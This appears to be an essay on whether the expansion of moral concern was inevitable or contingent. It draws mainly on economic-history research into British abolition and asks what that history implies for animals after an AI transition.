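# Was the widening of moral concern inevitable? Abolition, rights, animal protection and what they imply for animals under advanced AI

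## The question and how history can answer it

Over the past 250 years, many societies abolished slavery, extended the vote and civil rights to people who had lacked them, and passed laws against cruelty to animals. Writers on ethics often describe these changes as the widening of a moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society values for their own sake. Historians have long disagreed about why it happened. Some give most of the credit to structural causes, broad social or economic forces such as industrialisation or rising income. Others give it to campaigners, and to the wars and accidents that gave campaigners their chance. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that almost every historian of British antislavery since the 1940s has had to address some version of the question of whether activists merely hastened the end of a doomed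 institution, or whether slavery would have lasted for further generations without them.

A similar question now arises about animals and artificial intelligence. In March 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, held a week-long debate on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or outperform people at all cognitive tasks. The organiser's post, *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, gives the main reason to doubt the statement: researchers are trying to build AI that follows human values, and current human values do not necessarily include concern for animal suffering.

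One argument for the statement rests on default growth, meaning growth in concern for animals that would happen without deliberate effort. If concern widens by itself as societies become rich and educated, then an AI transition (the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work, research and decision-making that humans now do) should benefit animals along with everyone else. *What could AI mean for animals?*, an Open Philanthropy newsletter essay written when experts could still describe AGI as perhaps decades away, reports that optimists expect an explosion of wealth, technology and moral concern to make factory farming (raising animals indoors at high density for low cost) obsolete. Pessimists fear value lock-in, in which the values that govern society, including present attitudes to farm animals, become fixed for a very long time.

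The essay responds to the optimists that the world already has enough wealth to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. A contributor to the *AGI & Animals Symposium*, a live discussion during the same debate week, made the related point that rich societies industrialised animal farming while their citizens reported more concern for animals. Neither remark refutes default growth, since concern might lag behind wealth by a century or so. But if concern widened in the past only because people campaigned at the right moment, there is no guarantee that it will widen for animals after an AI transition. Nobody has observed such a transition, so the evidence has to come from earlier changes.

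### Same date, later date, never

A change is contingent if it could easily have failed to happen, or come much later, had particular people or events been different. It is inevitable if broad forces would have produced it sooner or later, whatever particular people did. A reform can be both if it was bound to happen eventually but the people who fought for it made it happen a hundred years sooner.

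In 1833 the British Parliament passed an Act abolishing slavery in most of its colonies. Someone who thinks this "would have happened anyway" may mean that Parliament would have passed much the same Act in the 1830s without the antislavery societies, or that it would have done so by 1900, or by 2100. All of these versions imply that slavery could not have lasted forever, but the later dates allow that the campaigners ended it decades or centuries sooner. A different claim is that abolition might never have come without them, and evidence that it would have been long delayed does not establish this.

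MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put contingency on a scale. Let T be the time for which some state of affairs lasts, given that a certain event happens, and let ΔT be the part of that time which exists only because of the event. Then

contingency = ΔT / T.

Contingency is 1 if the state of affairs would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event made no difference to how long it lasted. In the worked example, the state of affairs would have been present in periods 2 and 3 anyway, and the event adds periods 1 and 4, so contingency is 2/4, or one half.

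Under this formula, if a campaign brings a change forward by a fixed number of years, the contingency of the change falls as its persistence (how long it lasts once made) rises. The philosopher Michael Plant, reviewing William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), supposes "generously" that the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it would otherwise have ended (Plant, in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*). If the world then stays free of legal slavery for 600 years in all, the contingency of that freedom is 0.5. If it stays free for a million years, the contingency is 0.0003. Plant makes a similar objection to MacAskill, that ending slavery three centuries sooner would be a magnificent achievement but a poor precedent for anyone who hopes to shape the next million years.

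Since nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, the framework also has a version that uses expected durations instead of known ones. This is sensible, but the resulting score doesn't distinguish between two of the claims above. A reform scores one half if it would certainly have arrived halfway through its span, but also if it had an even chance of arriving on its actual date and an even chance of never arriving. We therefore still need to state which claim is at issue when we give a score.

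If values lock in, a reform that would otherwise have come later may never come. Suppose, with invented dates, that a ban on factory farming would come without a campaign in 2150, but that campaigners could win it in 2050. If the ban then lasts 10,000 years, the campaign accounts for only the first hundred, and contingency is 0.01. Now suppose that values freeze in 2100. With the campaign, the ban is already in force and stays in force. Without it, the ban never arrives, and contingency is 1. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) notes in a footnote that merely speeding up the growth of concern can change where society ends up, if it alters the values people hold at the moment of lock-in. A delay of fifty years, which a historian of slavery might see as a mild form of contingency, could therefore decide whether animals are ever protected.

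Writers on abolition differ widely on this scale. MacAskill takes seriously a delay of centuries or even millennia, and concludes that the modern world could have been one with widespread legal slavery. Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian he relies on most, holds that the British antislavery movement might just as easily never have occurred. Plant thinks the contingency of rights movements is low, "on the order of decades", because many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. He argues that if Peter Singer had not published *Animal Liberation*, his 1975 book against the mistreatment of animals, somebody else would surely have had the thought. This is plausible for ideas, but it is less clear that it tells us much about laws. According to Brown, as Wyman-McCarthy reports his account, most eighteenth-century Britons already sensed that slavery was wrong, and for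 a long time this sense led to very little.

Scholars who agree that abolition was contingent can also mean different things by the word, for which *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* lists eight common uses. Wyman-McCarthy observes that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, in particular the unusual conditions in Britain after it lost its American colonies, while MacAskill stresses the contingency of the choices that activists made. The difference matters because campaigners today can imitate those choices but can do little to produce such a moment, though they can be ready for one.

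### What it means for the circle to widen

The image of moral concern as a circle dates back at least to the second century, when the Stoic philosopher Hierocles described circles of duty around each person, strongest towards those closest. He did not discuss their growth over time. In 1869 the historian William Lecky described a "natural history" of morals in which benevolent affection extends to more and more individuals. Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) made the image popular and added the claim that reasoning drives the expansion.

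By Anthis and Paez's definition, a community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier time if and only if the community now gives more consideration to a number of beings who received less than full consideration at that time. Moral circle expansion therefore includes both admitting new beings and giving more weight to those already in the circle. The definition does not specify whether beings qualify through sentience (the capacity for good and bad experiences), rationality or simply being alive. It is also morally neutral, so one can hold that a circle expanded and that the expansion was a mistake.

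However, the definition covers only gross expansion, so a society could meet it while dropping other beings altogether. Measuring net expansion requires subtracting the losses, and it is not obvious whether to count groups or individuals. Anthis and Paez imagine a society that stops considering a group of 1,000 individuals and begins to consider two groups of 100 each. Its moral circle has gained one group but lost a net 800 individuals. The choice of what to count matters in practice for animals, because a gain for a few million dogs can come in the same decade as a loss for billions of chickens.

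The answer also depends on which kind of concern is measured. Anthis and Paez distinguish the attitudinal moral circle, which people report, from the behavioural one, which their choices imply. In a survey they cite, around 87 per cent of American adults agreed that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans can. Yet some 99 per cent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6 per cent since 1999. Anthis and Paez conclude that the attitudinal circle appears to be growing in some societies, while the behavioural circle has clearly narrowed, given the more than 100 billion animals they count on factory farms worldwide.

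*The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* uses three invented people to show how far attitude and conduct can differ even in one person. John does not think animals' interests matter, but he is vegan because he believes that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to humans. Mary thinks their interests matter but does not change her behavior, because the effort is too great or other causes seem more pressing. Susan also cares about animals, but she supports factory farming because she believes that any existence is better for them than none. Mary and Susan have wider moral circles than John if attitude is the measure, but John's conduct is better for animals.

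Law is a third thing to measure, and it may not change along with attitudes or treatment. A legislature can pass a cruelty statute that nobody enforces, or exempt the farms where most animals live. One participant in the March 2026 symposium argued that the total welfare of animals has had no correlation with human moral intentions, and has changed mostly because people put land to new uses. That total includes wild animals, so a cage ban could still do a good deal for the hens it covers. But the argument is a reason not to infer how well animals live from the laws alone.

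For someone who cares about the far future, the essay with John and Mary very tentatively favours watching attitudes, because future decision-makers will probably have better knowledge and more control over their surroundings than people have now, so what they want will matter more. The essay also concedes that habits can shape attitudes, since people adjust their beliefs to fit what they do. If that effect is strong, a society that eats factory-farmed meat for another fifty years may lose its concern for animals.

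Moral concern also does not fall off evenly from a centre. Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* points out that people grant concern by degrees and along many separate dimensions, including kinship, geographical distance, distance in time, intelligence and cuteness. One person may care about every animal alive today and hardly at all about the year 2300, while another cares about all future humans and no animals. When psychologists asked people to rate their moral concern, the ratings ran roughly from family and friends through outsiders to intelligent animals, then less sentient animals, then plants, and finally villains, even though villains are human and may live nearby. Concern for animals is similarly uneven. Many people in the West feel revulsion at eating dogs but give almost no thought to the welfare of fish.

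Some moral circles have also shrunk. Anthis and Paez note that some societies now give less weight to ancestors and supernatural beings than they once did. They add that some Roman philosophers included all animals in their discussions of natural rights, whereas modern philosophers preferred a sphere of justice that excluded them. They state that further expansion is not inevitable. Critics of the metaphor object that the picture of a steadily growing circle suggests that expansion is inevitable before anyone has looked at the evidence.

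### Electricity and neckties

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks whether the abolition of slavery resembles the use of electricity or the wearing of neckties. Electricity was more or less bound to spread once people had the idea. Neckties also became nearly universal among the world's office workers, but this was an accident of culture, and something else could just as well have caught on. Near-universal adoption is therefore not enough to show that a practice was bound to spread, and one also needs to know how it spread.

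The most direct test is whether a practice arose independently in different societies. Societies with little contact should each arrive at an inevitable practice, such as using electricity, but differ on contingent ones, such as wearing neckties. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast interviewed Brown, applies this test to slavery. People in many slaveholding civilisations questioned the institution, and enslaved people attacked it repeatedly, but no enduring and successful moral campaign against it arose before the British one of the eighteenth century. That single origin in several thousand years is a clue that the campaign was contingent.

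A single origin is weaker evidence of contingency than it may appear. Perhaps the necessary conditions, whatever they are (cheap print, say, or a parliament open to petitions), came together in Britain first and would have come together elsewhere by 1900. Once Britain had acted, nobody could find out. Repeated invention can also make an outcome look more inevitable than it was. If two engineers read the same journals and build the same device in the same year, that shows the device was likely given those journals, but not whether the journals were likely. Plant's observation that many people hit on the same moral ideas at once has the same limitation, since most of them were reading each other's work.

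People can also disagree about what counts as an origin. The philosopher Eric Schliesser complains that MacAskill shows no interest in the many cultures that did without slavery, or in the early Stoics, who arguably opposed it (Schliesser 2022, *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*). A society that never held slaves has not abolished slavery, so these cases can't simply be counted as further origins. But they do make it harder to assume that every society would have kept slavery if Britain had not intervened.

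A second test is to trace how a practice spread from place to place. Officials wear neckties in nearly every country, but this is little evidence that neckties were inevitable, because countries copied one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. MacAskill admits that it applies to abolition, which happened essentially once, in one global wave, so there are no separate histories to compare. Even France, which had antislavery thinkers of its own, got its abolitionist society from a man who had met the British campaigners in London. Dozens of national abolition laws may therefore count as only one independent case, or a few.

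But electricity also spread from a small number of places. It is distinctive because people wanted it wherever it arrived, without anyone pressuring them, and kept it. So the historian has to ask whether a country adopted a reform under pressure or out of imitation, and whether the reform survived after the pressure ended.

Timing offers an easier test, which can at least rule causes out. Homes get electric light after someone builds a power station, so the date the station is built predicts when the homes get light. If British slavery ended because it no longer paid, profits should have fallen before Parliament acted, but Anthis and Paez cite research which found that the slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Britain abolished it in 1807. Timing is much weaker as evidence that something was a cause. Anthis and Paez describe measured wealth as flat for thousands of years until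 it rose sharply in the mid-1800s. Almost any reform of the past two centuries will therefore coincide with growth, whether or not growth caused it, though the abolition of the slave trade came before the rise.

Economists try to do better by comparing places more and less exposed to the proposed cause. If factory work turned people against slavery, factory towns should have sent Parliament more antislavery petitions than otherwise similar farming towns. For neckties, we would expect climate and income to predict little, and contact with people who already wore them to predict a great deal. But the places compared may differ in other ways. Factory towns may also have had more newspapers and more religious dissenters, and these could explain the extra petitions.

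One answer to that objection is a natural experiment, an event that changes the proposed cause in some places but not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Examples are a border that cuts through a uniform region and a reform that passes in one province by a single vote. Such events can show convincingly that a cause had an effect, but they are rare in the history of moral change, and showing an effect doesn't settle whether the change was inevitable. A comparison over twenty years can show that a campaign made a law pass sooner, but not that the provinces without a campaign would never have passed it. If those provinces pass it in year thirty, the campaign affected only when the law passed, not whether it did.

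The results of all these tests also depend on what the investigator decides to explain. MacAskill largely sets aside the resistance of enslaved people because it was common to slave societies throughout history, and so cannot explain why a successful campaign arose in Britain when it did. He looks instead for the parts of the story that seem unexpected. Schliesser objects that this leaves out revolution, war and the buying-off of slaveholders, so that only a story about moral reformers remains. He seems to be right about the method. A factor that is present everywhere cannot explain why Britain went first, but it may still have been necessary for abolition to happen anywhere. An investigator who collects only the surprising causes of an event will also tend to conclude that the event was surprising.

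Six causes of the widening of concern have serious support:

- Economic interest: people with power gave up slavery and similar practices when these stopped paying.
- Industrialisation: machines and wage labour reduced the need for forced labour, and created classes of people with no stake in it.
- Campaigns: organised reformers changed what the public would tolerate and what legislators would vote for, sometimes at great economic cost.
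- War and accident: revolutions, lost colonies, changes of government and well-timed deaths opened or closed the way for reforms that might otherwise have gone differently.
- Reasoning: people who accept an argument on behalf of one group come under pressure to accept it for the next, and eventually for animals.
- Wealth: people whose own needs are secure can better afford to care about others, and to pay for the changes that such care requires.

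## Economic interest, industrialisation and the end of British slavery

Of the six causes, economic interest offers the strongest case for inevitability. If slavery stopped being profitable, the people who had profited from it would have given it up eventually, and the antislavery societies could have changed the date by only a few years. Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made the classic version of this argument in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944).

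*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) summarises Williams's argument that profits from the slave trade helped to pay for Britain's first factories, and that industry then outgrew the trade. In his account, Britain's West Indian colonies became less important as customers for British goods, and their sugar became less profitable as new suppliers such as Brazil and Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) brought more to the world market. The trade rules that protected colonial planters also hindered manufacturers who wanted wider markets. The planters lost middle-class support, and slavery was then abolished. Williams took a low view of the campaigners' motives, and *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) quotes him as calling their work "one of the greatest propaganda movements of all time".

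Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished the slave trade against its own economic interest. The figures for the years before 1807 support him. Britain's shares of the transatlantic slave trade and of world sugar production were both rising. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), report that British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06.

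The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, the period in which Parliament voted to end the slave trade. By this measure, the slave economy's relative decline had not yet begun. This is evidence against Williams's argument even if the argument concerns the slave economy's relative size, which could shrink while sugar grew every year if cotton and iron grew faster.

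Williams's argument looks stronger for the Act of 1833, because by then the British sugar colonies were losing ground. In the 35 years after 1807, their output fell by nearly 25 per cent, while that of competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. However, Kaufmann and Pape attribute this to the 1807 ban on the slave trade, which cut off the British planters' supply of labour while their rivals went on importing slaves. If they are right, the decline cannot explain why Britain passed the ban. The decline also did not affect every colony. Leon-Ablan finds that between 1826 and 1831 sugar exports to Britain rose steeply from British Guiana and Trinidad, and fell only a little from Jamaica.

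Kaufmann and Pape regard the claim that West Indian slavery was in decline as discredited. Figueroa and Fouka are more sympathetic to Williams. They accept that historians have disputed the fall in profits, but cite 2022 work by Heblich, Redding and Voth, who found that slaveholding made parts of Britain richer and moved them from farming towards manufacturing. If they are right, slavery helped create the industrial interests that later opposed it.

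### What abolition cost

If slavery had stopped paying, Britain should have been able to end it cheaply. Kaufmann and Pape, who are political scientists, estimate instead that the campaign against the slave trade cost British society an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They reached this figure by adding up eight kinds of loss, each as a yearly average:

| Source of loss | Percentage of national income |
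|---|---|
| The slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Lost business in shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 |

These components add up to 1.95, which is 0.17 more than Kaufmann and Pape's total. The difference equals the line for West African exports, so they may have left that line out to avoid counting the same goods twice. Either way, the figure is close to 2 per cent.

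Most of this is income that Britain gave up. Government spending on patrols, diplomacy and compensation comes to only 0.14 per cent a year. The rest depends on an estimate of what Britain would have earned if it had stayed in the business, and that estimate is sensitive to how easily merchants could have put their ships and capital to other uses. Still, the £20 million that Parliament granted to slave owners in 1833 was about 5 per cent of a year's GDP, and the Treasury finished repaying the loan that funded it only in 2015.

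Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign also killed about 5,000 British people, most of them through disease. The Royal Navy's West Africa Squadron had the heaviest losses, which Sullivan puts at around 2,000 seamen in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. Kaufmann and Pape's total also includes deaths in army garrisons, on inland expeditions, among officials in Sierra Leone and in other squadrons. They add that the campaign strained relations with France and the United States, which saw the searching of ships as a bid for control of the seas, and that Britain had a war scare with the Americans in 1841.

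It is hard to find a group in Britain that gained economically from abolition. The movement's core was middle-class Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who paid more for their sugar like everyone else. The historian Howard Temperley thought Britain would have served its interests best by expanding the slave trade, which it could have dominated while outproducing Cuba and Brazil. He was discussing David Brion Davis's work in a 2006 essay quoted by The Victorian Web.

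*The long campaign* (2025), by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, examines the naval patrols. According to a summary of its results on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols began small and took up more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, around 1850. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but reduced the slave trade only modestly. The large fall came when Brazil, the biggest remaining market, passed a law against the trade in 1850. Britain contributed to that law too, because an 1845 Act of Parliament had allowed its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships.

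The patrols were expensive enough that some politicians tried to end them. Gwee and Tan studied the votes on these attempts and found that principled opposition to the slave trade explained support for the patrols better than any other factor. Britain would have had little reason to continue the patrols through the Crimean War if it had abolished the trade only because it was no longer profitable.

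This is good evidence about why Britain persisted, but weaker evidence about why it acted in 1807. Once Parliament had banned the slave trade to British planters, they had a motive to want their foreign competitors to lose it too. Kaufmann and Pape reject this explanation for the later decades. They argue that by the late 1830s a further cut in the supply of slaves would mainly have made tropical produce more expensive, which most of British society did not want.

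### Industry and the balance of power

The costs count against the claim that slavery ended because it stopped being profitable, but industry and abolition could still be linked in another way. In a working paper, Figueroa and Fouka use a simple model to propose that industrialisation gave money and influence to people who already disliked slavery and had little to lose from ending it.

A group can join the campaign against slavery or stay out. Let v be the value that the group places on abolition and s the income that it draws from slavery, so that success is worth v − s to it. Joining has a cost, c, and raises the campaign's chance of success by some amount, d. A group that stays out still gets v − s if the others win without it, so joining is worthwhile only if d(v − s) is at least as large as c. In other words, the group joins when

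v ≥ s + c/d.

The cost c falls as more people take part, since signing a petition is easier when half the town has already signed it. The contribution d rises with the group's power, which in the model depends on its income.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that some manufacturers have v = 10, s = 2 and c = 3. While they are poor, their support adds 0.3 to the chance of success. Their threshold is 2 + 3/0.3 = 12, which is above their v of 10, so they stay out. If they grow rich enough for their support to add 0.5, the threshold falls to 8 and they join, though they care no more about slavery than before. Their joining makes it easier for others to join. If it lowers c from 3 to 2 for a group of shopkeepers with the same v and s, whose support still adds only 0.3, the shopkeepers' threshold falls from 12 to about 8.7 and they join too. Planters with s = 20 stay out throughout.

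Once a campaign looks likely to win, one more group adds little to its chances and may prefer to let the others do the work, so the cascade continues only if the fall in cost outweighs this incentive to stay out. But the model fits the order of events in Britain, where Quakers with strong convictions moved first, manufacturers became prominent as they grew richer, and by 1833 about a fifth of men over 15 had signed a petition.

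The model includes a weaker form of Williams's argument. As industry grows, slavery provides a smaller part of most people's income, so they have less reason to defend it. Industry also changes who has power, and this second effect works even if slavery is as profitable as ever. That idea comes more from Davis than from Williams. Davis saw abolition as part of the outlook of a rising industrial class that relied on free labour. In later work, Drescher stressed the artisans and miners whose signatures filled the petitions, and the model includes them among the groups that join after richer allies have joined.

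### Petitions from mill and coal country

To test the model, Figueroa and Fouka collected 12,124 antislavery petitions from the campaign years between 1788 and 1833 and assigned them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. Nobody had recorded local industry year by year, so they built two substitute measures. One multiplies the share of a parish lying over coal by national coal consumption in that year. The other multiplies the logarithm of the number of water mills in the parish in the fifteenth century by an index of national industrial output. Both measures rise fastest in the places best suited to industry, for reasons unrelated to what people there thought about slavery in 1788.

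They then compared each parish with itself over time, to remove fixed differences between parishes, and controlled for anything that affected all parishes alike in a given year. Over the whole period, petitions from the parishes with the most coal grew by 19.4 per cent more than petitions from parishes with none. The difference was 21 per cent between parishes with ten medieval mills and those with none. These percentages are approximate because most parishes sent no petitions in most years and the calculation uses the logarithm of one plus the number of petitions.

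Coal parishes might also have differed from others in ways that mattered more over time. When Figueroa and Fouka allowed trends to vary with a parish's terrain, farmland and distance from London, ports and towns, the coal estimate fell by about a third and the mill estimate by a fifth. That would leave differences of roughly 13 and 17 per cent respectively. Adding the numbers of Quaker meeting houses and local gentry barely changed these estimates.

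They also tried to isolate the mills whose location was determined by geography. A mill needs a good flow of water and a drop in height, so they used the combination of the two to predict where medieval mills stood. Petitions still rose with industry, but the estimated effect was about twenty times larger than in the simpler calculation. They offer possible reasons, such as older mills in rich, conservative areas masking the effect, but after a jump that large it is safer to rely on the direction of the result than on its size.

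Industrial parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, but not more petitions defending slavery and the slave trade. This helps rule out the explanation that growing towns petitioned more about everything.

Parish totals cannot show who signed the petitions, so Figueroa and Fouka turned to one of the few that survive, which 2,348 people in Manchester signed in 1806. Local historians have matched 281 of them to occupations in trade directories of the time. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43, followed by textile workers, with 42. But the town had many more textile workers than manufacturers. Measured against an 1813 census, 7.8 per cent of manufacturers had signed, compared with 0.5 per cent of textile workers. The real difference may have been smaller, because trade directories were probably more likely to list factory owners than the weavers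 they employed.

Manufacturers also signed earlier, on page 3 of the roll on average, compared with page 5 for people with other known occupations. People usually had to walk to an inn, shop or church to sign, so signing early may indicate commitment. It may also indicate rank, since organisers sometimes put eminent names at the top to attract others. Both explanations fit the model, in which manufacturers matter because they have influence.

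### The votes of 1833

In Parliament the link between industry and opposition to slavery was stronger. The bill that became the Act of 1833 passed its second reading unopposed, so there is no record of how individual members of Parliament (MPs) voted on abolition itself. Figueroa and Fouka instead use the votes on the bill's terms. They count an MP as antislavery if he voted at least once for lower compensation to owners or for a shorter "apprenticeship", the period during which former slaves had to keep working for their old masters.

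About 37 per cent of all MPs did so. Those with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely to do so than other MPs. This gap falls to 27 points after adjusting for party, religion, education and the kind of place an MP represented. The table gives the adjusted gap for each group and the share of its members who appear in a database of British slave owners and people connected to their estates.

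| Group of MPs | Share with ties to slave ownership | Gap in antislavery voting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | 4% (1 of 25) | +27.1 |
| Nobility | 7–8% | −10.5 |
| Gentry | 15% | −1.4 |
| Merchants | 30% | −1.9 |
| MPs with slave ties | all | −21.2 |

Figueroa and Fouka argue that income from slavery cannot be the whole explanation, because the nobility had fewer ties to it than merchants or gentry and yet supported abolition less. This is less convincing than it looks, because the adjusted gaps already exclude the effect of an MP's own slave ties. On a purely economic account, the gaps for merchants and gentry should therefore be near zero, and they are. The nobility's gap narrowly misses statistical significance. The industrialists are better evidence, since their gap is still 27 points after adjustment. But only 25 of them sat in a House of more than 500, so they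 can't have carried any vote by themselves.

To measure values directly, Figueroa and Fouka counted moral words in about 7,800 parliamentary speeches. Words about harm and fairness raised the score for universalism, the moral outlook in which concern falls off little with social distance, and words about loyalty and authority lowered it. Industrialists scored higher than other MPs, even in debates unrelated to slavery, and the nobility scored lower. But the industrialists' lead was small, and it halved and was no longer statistically significant in comparisons of speeches from the same debate. The word list also dates from 2009, so it is only a rough measure of the values expressed in speeches from the 1830s.

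Universalism in this sense need not mean kindness. Josiah Wedgwood, a pottery manufacturer and prominent abolitionist, ran his own works autocratically. Kaufmann and Pape go further and doubt that concern for distant strangers was the main motive. In their account, the abolitionists wanted above all to purge English society of corruption, of which the slave trade was one form. They suspect that no society will sacrifice so much purely to benefit foreigners. If they are right, the moral circle widened in this case partly as a by-product of a campaign for reform at home.

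### A structural cause without a profit motive

The parish results point to a structural cause. Support for abolition grew faster where coal and water power made industry grow faster, and campaigners had no influence over where those resources were. Williams argued that manufacturers wanted to be rid of a system that held back their trade, whereas the model requires only that they had less to lose from abolition than the planters did.

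Figueroa and Fouka looked for signs of a direct gain and found none. Adam Smith had argued in 1776 that the sugar colonies absorbed British capital and that slaves worked badly because they could own nothing. If manufacturers opposed slavery for these reasons, MPs who favoured free trade should have opposed it too, and their views should explain much of the industrialists' behaviour. But controlling for MPs' positions on free trade and the Corn Laws (tariffs on grain) lowers the industrialists' gap only from 27.1 points to 26.6. Textile mill owners, who depended on raw cotton, voted much like other industrialists, although there were too few of them for this to be strong evidence.

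The industrialists were not simply trying to win votes, either. They were no more likely than other MPs to have pledged support for abolition before the election, and they were not especially responsive to local strikes or riots.

The evidence has two limits that matter for the question of inevitability. The method removes any change common to all parishes, so it can show that industrial parishes petitioned more than others, but not how much of the national rise in petitioning came from industry. It also cannot separate the effect of industry from that of organisation. Figueroa and Fouka note that Quakers probably concentrated their efforts on fast-growing industrial areas, so part of the apparent effect of coal may come from its influence on where campaigners went. The manufacturers' support also depended on there being a campaign to join.

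The model also takes people's values as given. Figueroa and Fouka say they do not know why industrialists were more universalist than other groups. Many industrialists came from modest families and belonged to dissenting churches, which explains why their outlook differed from the aristocracy's but not why it was more universalist. This matters because a rising class with little stake in slavery would not have helped the enslaved if it had no objection to slavery.

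### Rival planters in 1807

Votes in Parliament shifted towards ending the slave trade within weeks, far faster than the decades-long growth of industry. In *Geopolitics and institutional change*, Leon-Ablan shows that MPs with ties to the Caribbean economy, who appeared to have the most to lose from abolition, moved towards it in large numbers between December 1806 and February 1807.

Leon-Ablan's explanation is the war with Napoleon. British victories had brought in new Caribbean colonies with large areas of undeveloped land suited to sugar, and their sugar qualified for the same favourable tariffs as sugar from the old colonies. With enough enslaved labourers, planters there could have flooded the protected British market. Established planters already had their workforce, so a ban on the slave trade would hurt their new rivals more than themselves. Leon-Ablan estimates that sugar prices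 and plantation profits would have been substantially lower if the trade had continued.

If he is right, the dispute between Williams and Drescher changes, because abolition could cost Britain as a whole a great deal and still profit a particular group whose votes mattered. Drescher's evidence of a flourishing trade therefore does not rule out self-interest as a motive. Planters in the older colonies feared the trade because it could develop the new ones. But this does not show that economic forces were bound to end slavery. The planters who switched sides wanted to keep their own slaves, and they had a reason to switch only because Britain had conquered particular islands and coasts in the war.

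Leon-Ablan claims that only the threat from the new colonies can credibly explain the switch. This is a strong claim, because MPs had other reasons to reconsider during those ten weeks, including the growing likelihood that the bill would pass. Both of his papers on abolition still appear to be working papers.

### Revolts and the price of slaves

Leon-Ablan's other study concerns resistance by enslaved people. MacAskill set this resistance aside as a constant of slave societies, but large revolts occurred in only some colonies, and Leon-Ablan uses this variation. Thousands rose in 1823 in Demerara, part of British Guiana. The largest revolt of the period, the Baptist War of 1831–32, began with a signal fire on one estate and spread across north-west Jamaica.

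The argument is that revolts made slaves and estates less valuable by destroying buildings, disrupting exports and forcing colonies to spend more on soldiers. Government compensation then became more attractive to owners in Britain, many of whom already found slaves hard to sell. Leon-Ablan supposes that these owners pressed their MPs to back abolition with compensation. Records of sales in Jamaica show that slave prices fell sharply after a revolt in the winter of 1823–24, long before Parliament seemed likely to end slavery. The Marquis of Chandos, chairman of the planters' lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 slaves.

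Leon-Ablan compared 192 English and Welsh borough constituencies. Those with more residents who owned slaves in rebellious colonies were more likely to have an MP who voted with the abolitionists in the summer of 1833. Eighty-nine constituencies voted with the abolitionists, and he attributes between 37 and 43 of those constituencies' votes to the revolts. The result also held within Jamaica, when he compared owners in the four parishes that the Baptist War reached with owners elsewhere on the island. Constituencies more exposed to revolts had not been more likely to elect a candidate who had pledged to support abolition, so they do not seem to have been more antislavery to begin with.

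Two of Leon-Ablan's comparisons give reason for caution. He reports that ties to three colonies without large revolts had no statistically significant effect on voting, as his argument requires. But the estimated effect for one of them, St Vincent, was slightly larger than for Jamaica, and was not significant only because it was less precise. For another, Antigua, his own appendix lists unrest in 1831 that involved thousands.

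A more serious difficulty is that he, like Figueroa and Fouka, had to rely on votes about the terms of abolition, in which the abolitionists wanted to give the owners less. One amendment would have cut the compensation from £20 million to £15 million. An owner who hoped to exchange his slaves for government money should have wanted his MP to vote against it. This fits Figueroa and Fouka's finding that MPs with their own ties to slavery mostly opposed the abolitionist side. So the revolts may well have shifted votes, but perhaps by another route, such as persuading people in well-connected towns that slavery could not last. After a revolt, petitions for abolition did increase in the towns most exposed to it.

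### What is left of "wealth did it"

Britain's growing wealth does not by itself explain why it gave up slavery. Noblemen in Parliament were rich and mostly owned no plantations, yet they were if anything less willing than others to support the abolitionists. Rising wealth mattered because much of it went to manufacturers, who mostly lacked ties to slavery and seem to have held different values. If the same growth had gone to sugar planters, it would have strengthened the defenders of slavery.

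The push from industry was also too gradual to explain the dates. The war better explains the switch of early 1807, and the revolts probably contributed to the timing and terms of the 1833 Act. If abolition would have come anyway, it would therefore have come later. How much later is uncertain, but there is little sign that slavery was dying for economic reasons. Slave ships carried an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. Brazil began enforcing its ban under British coercion in 1850, and Cuba did so in 1867.

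Economic interest is better supported as a cause of abolition in other countries. Figueroa and Fouka review one study which finds that political support for slavery in the American South declined as the region lost its advantage in growing cotton, and another which finds that Brazilian districts able to draw on immigrant labour were more willing to vote for emancipation. Slavery might also have become unprofitable for British planters in another fifty or a hundred years. Industrialisation makes it harder to believe that Parliament would have protected them indefinitely, since a growing share of the country had no stake in sugar. But people with no stake in slavery could also have ignored it, as most Britons had for two centuries.

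## Campaigners, war and accident in the antislavery movement

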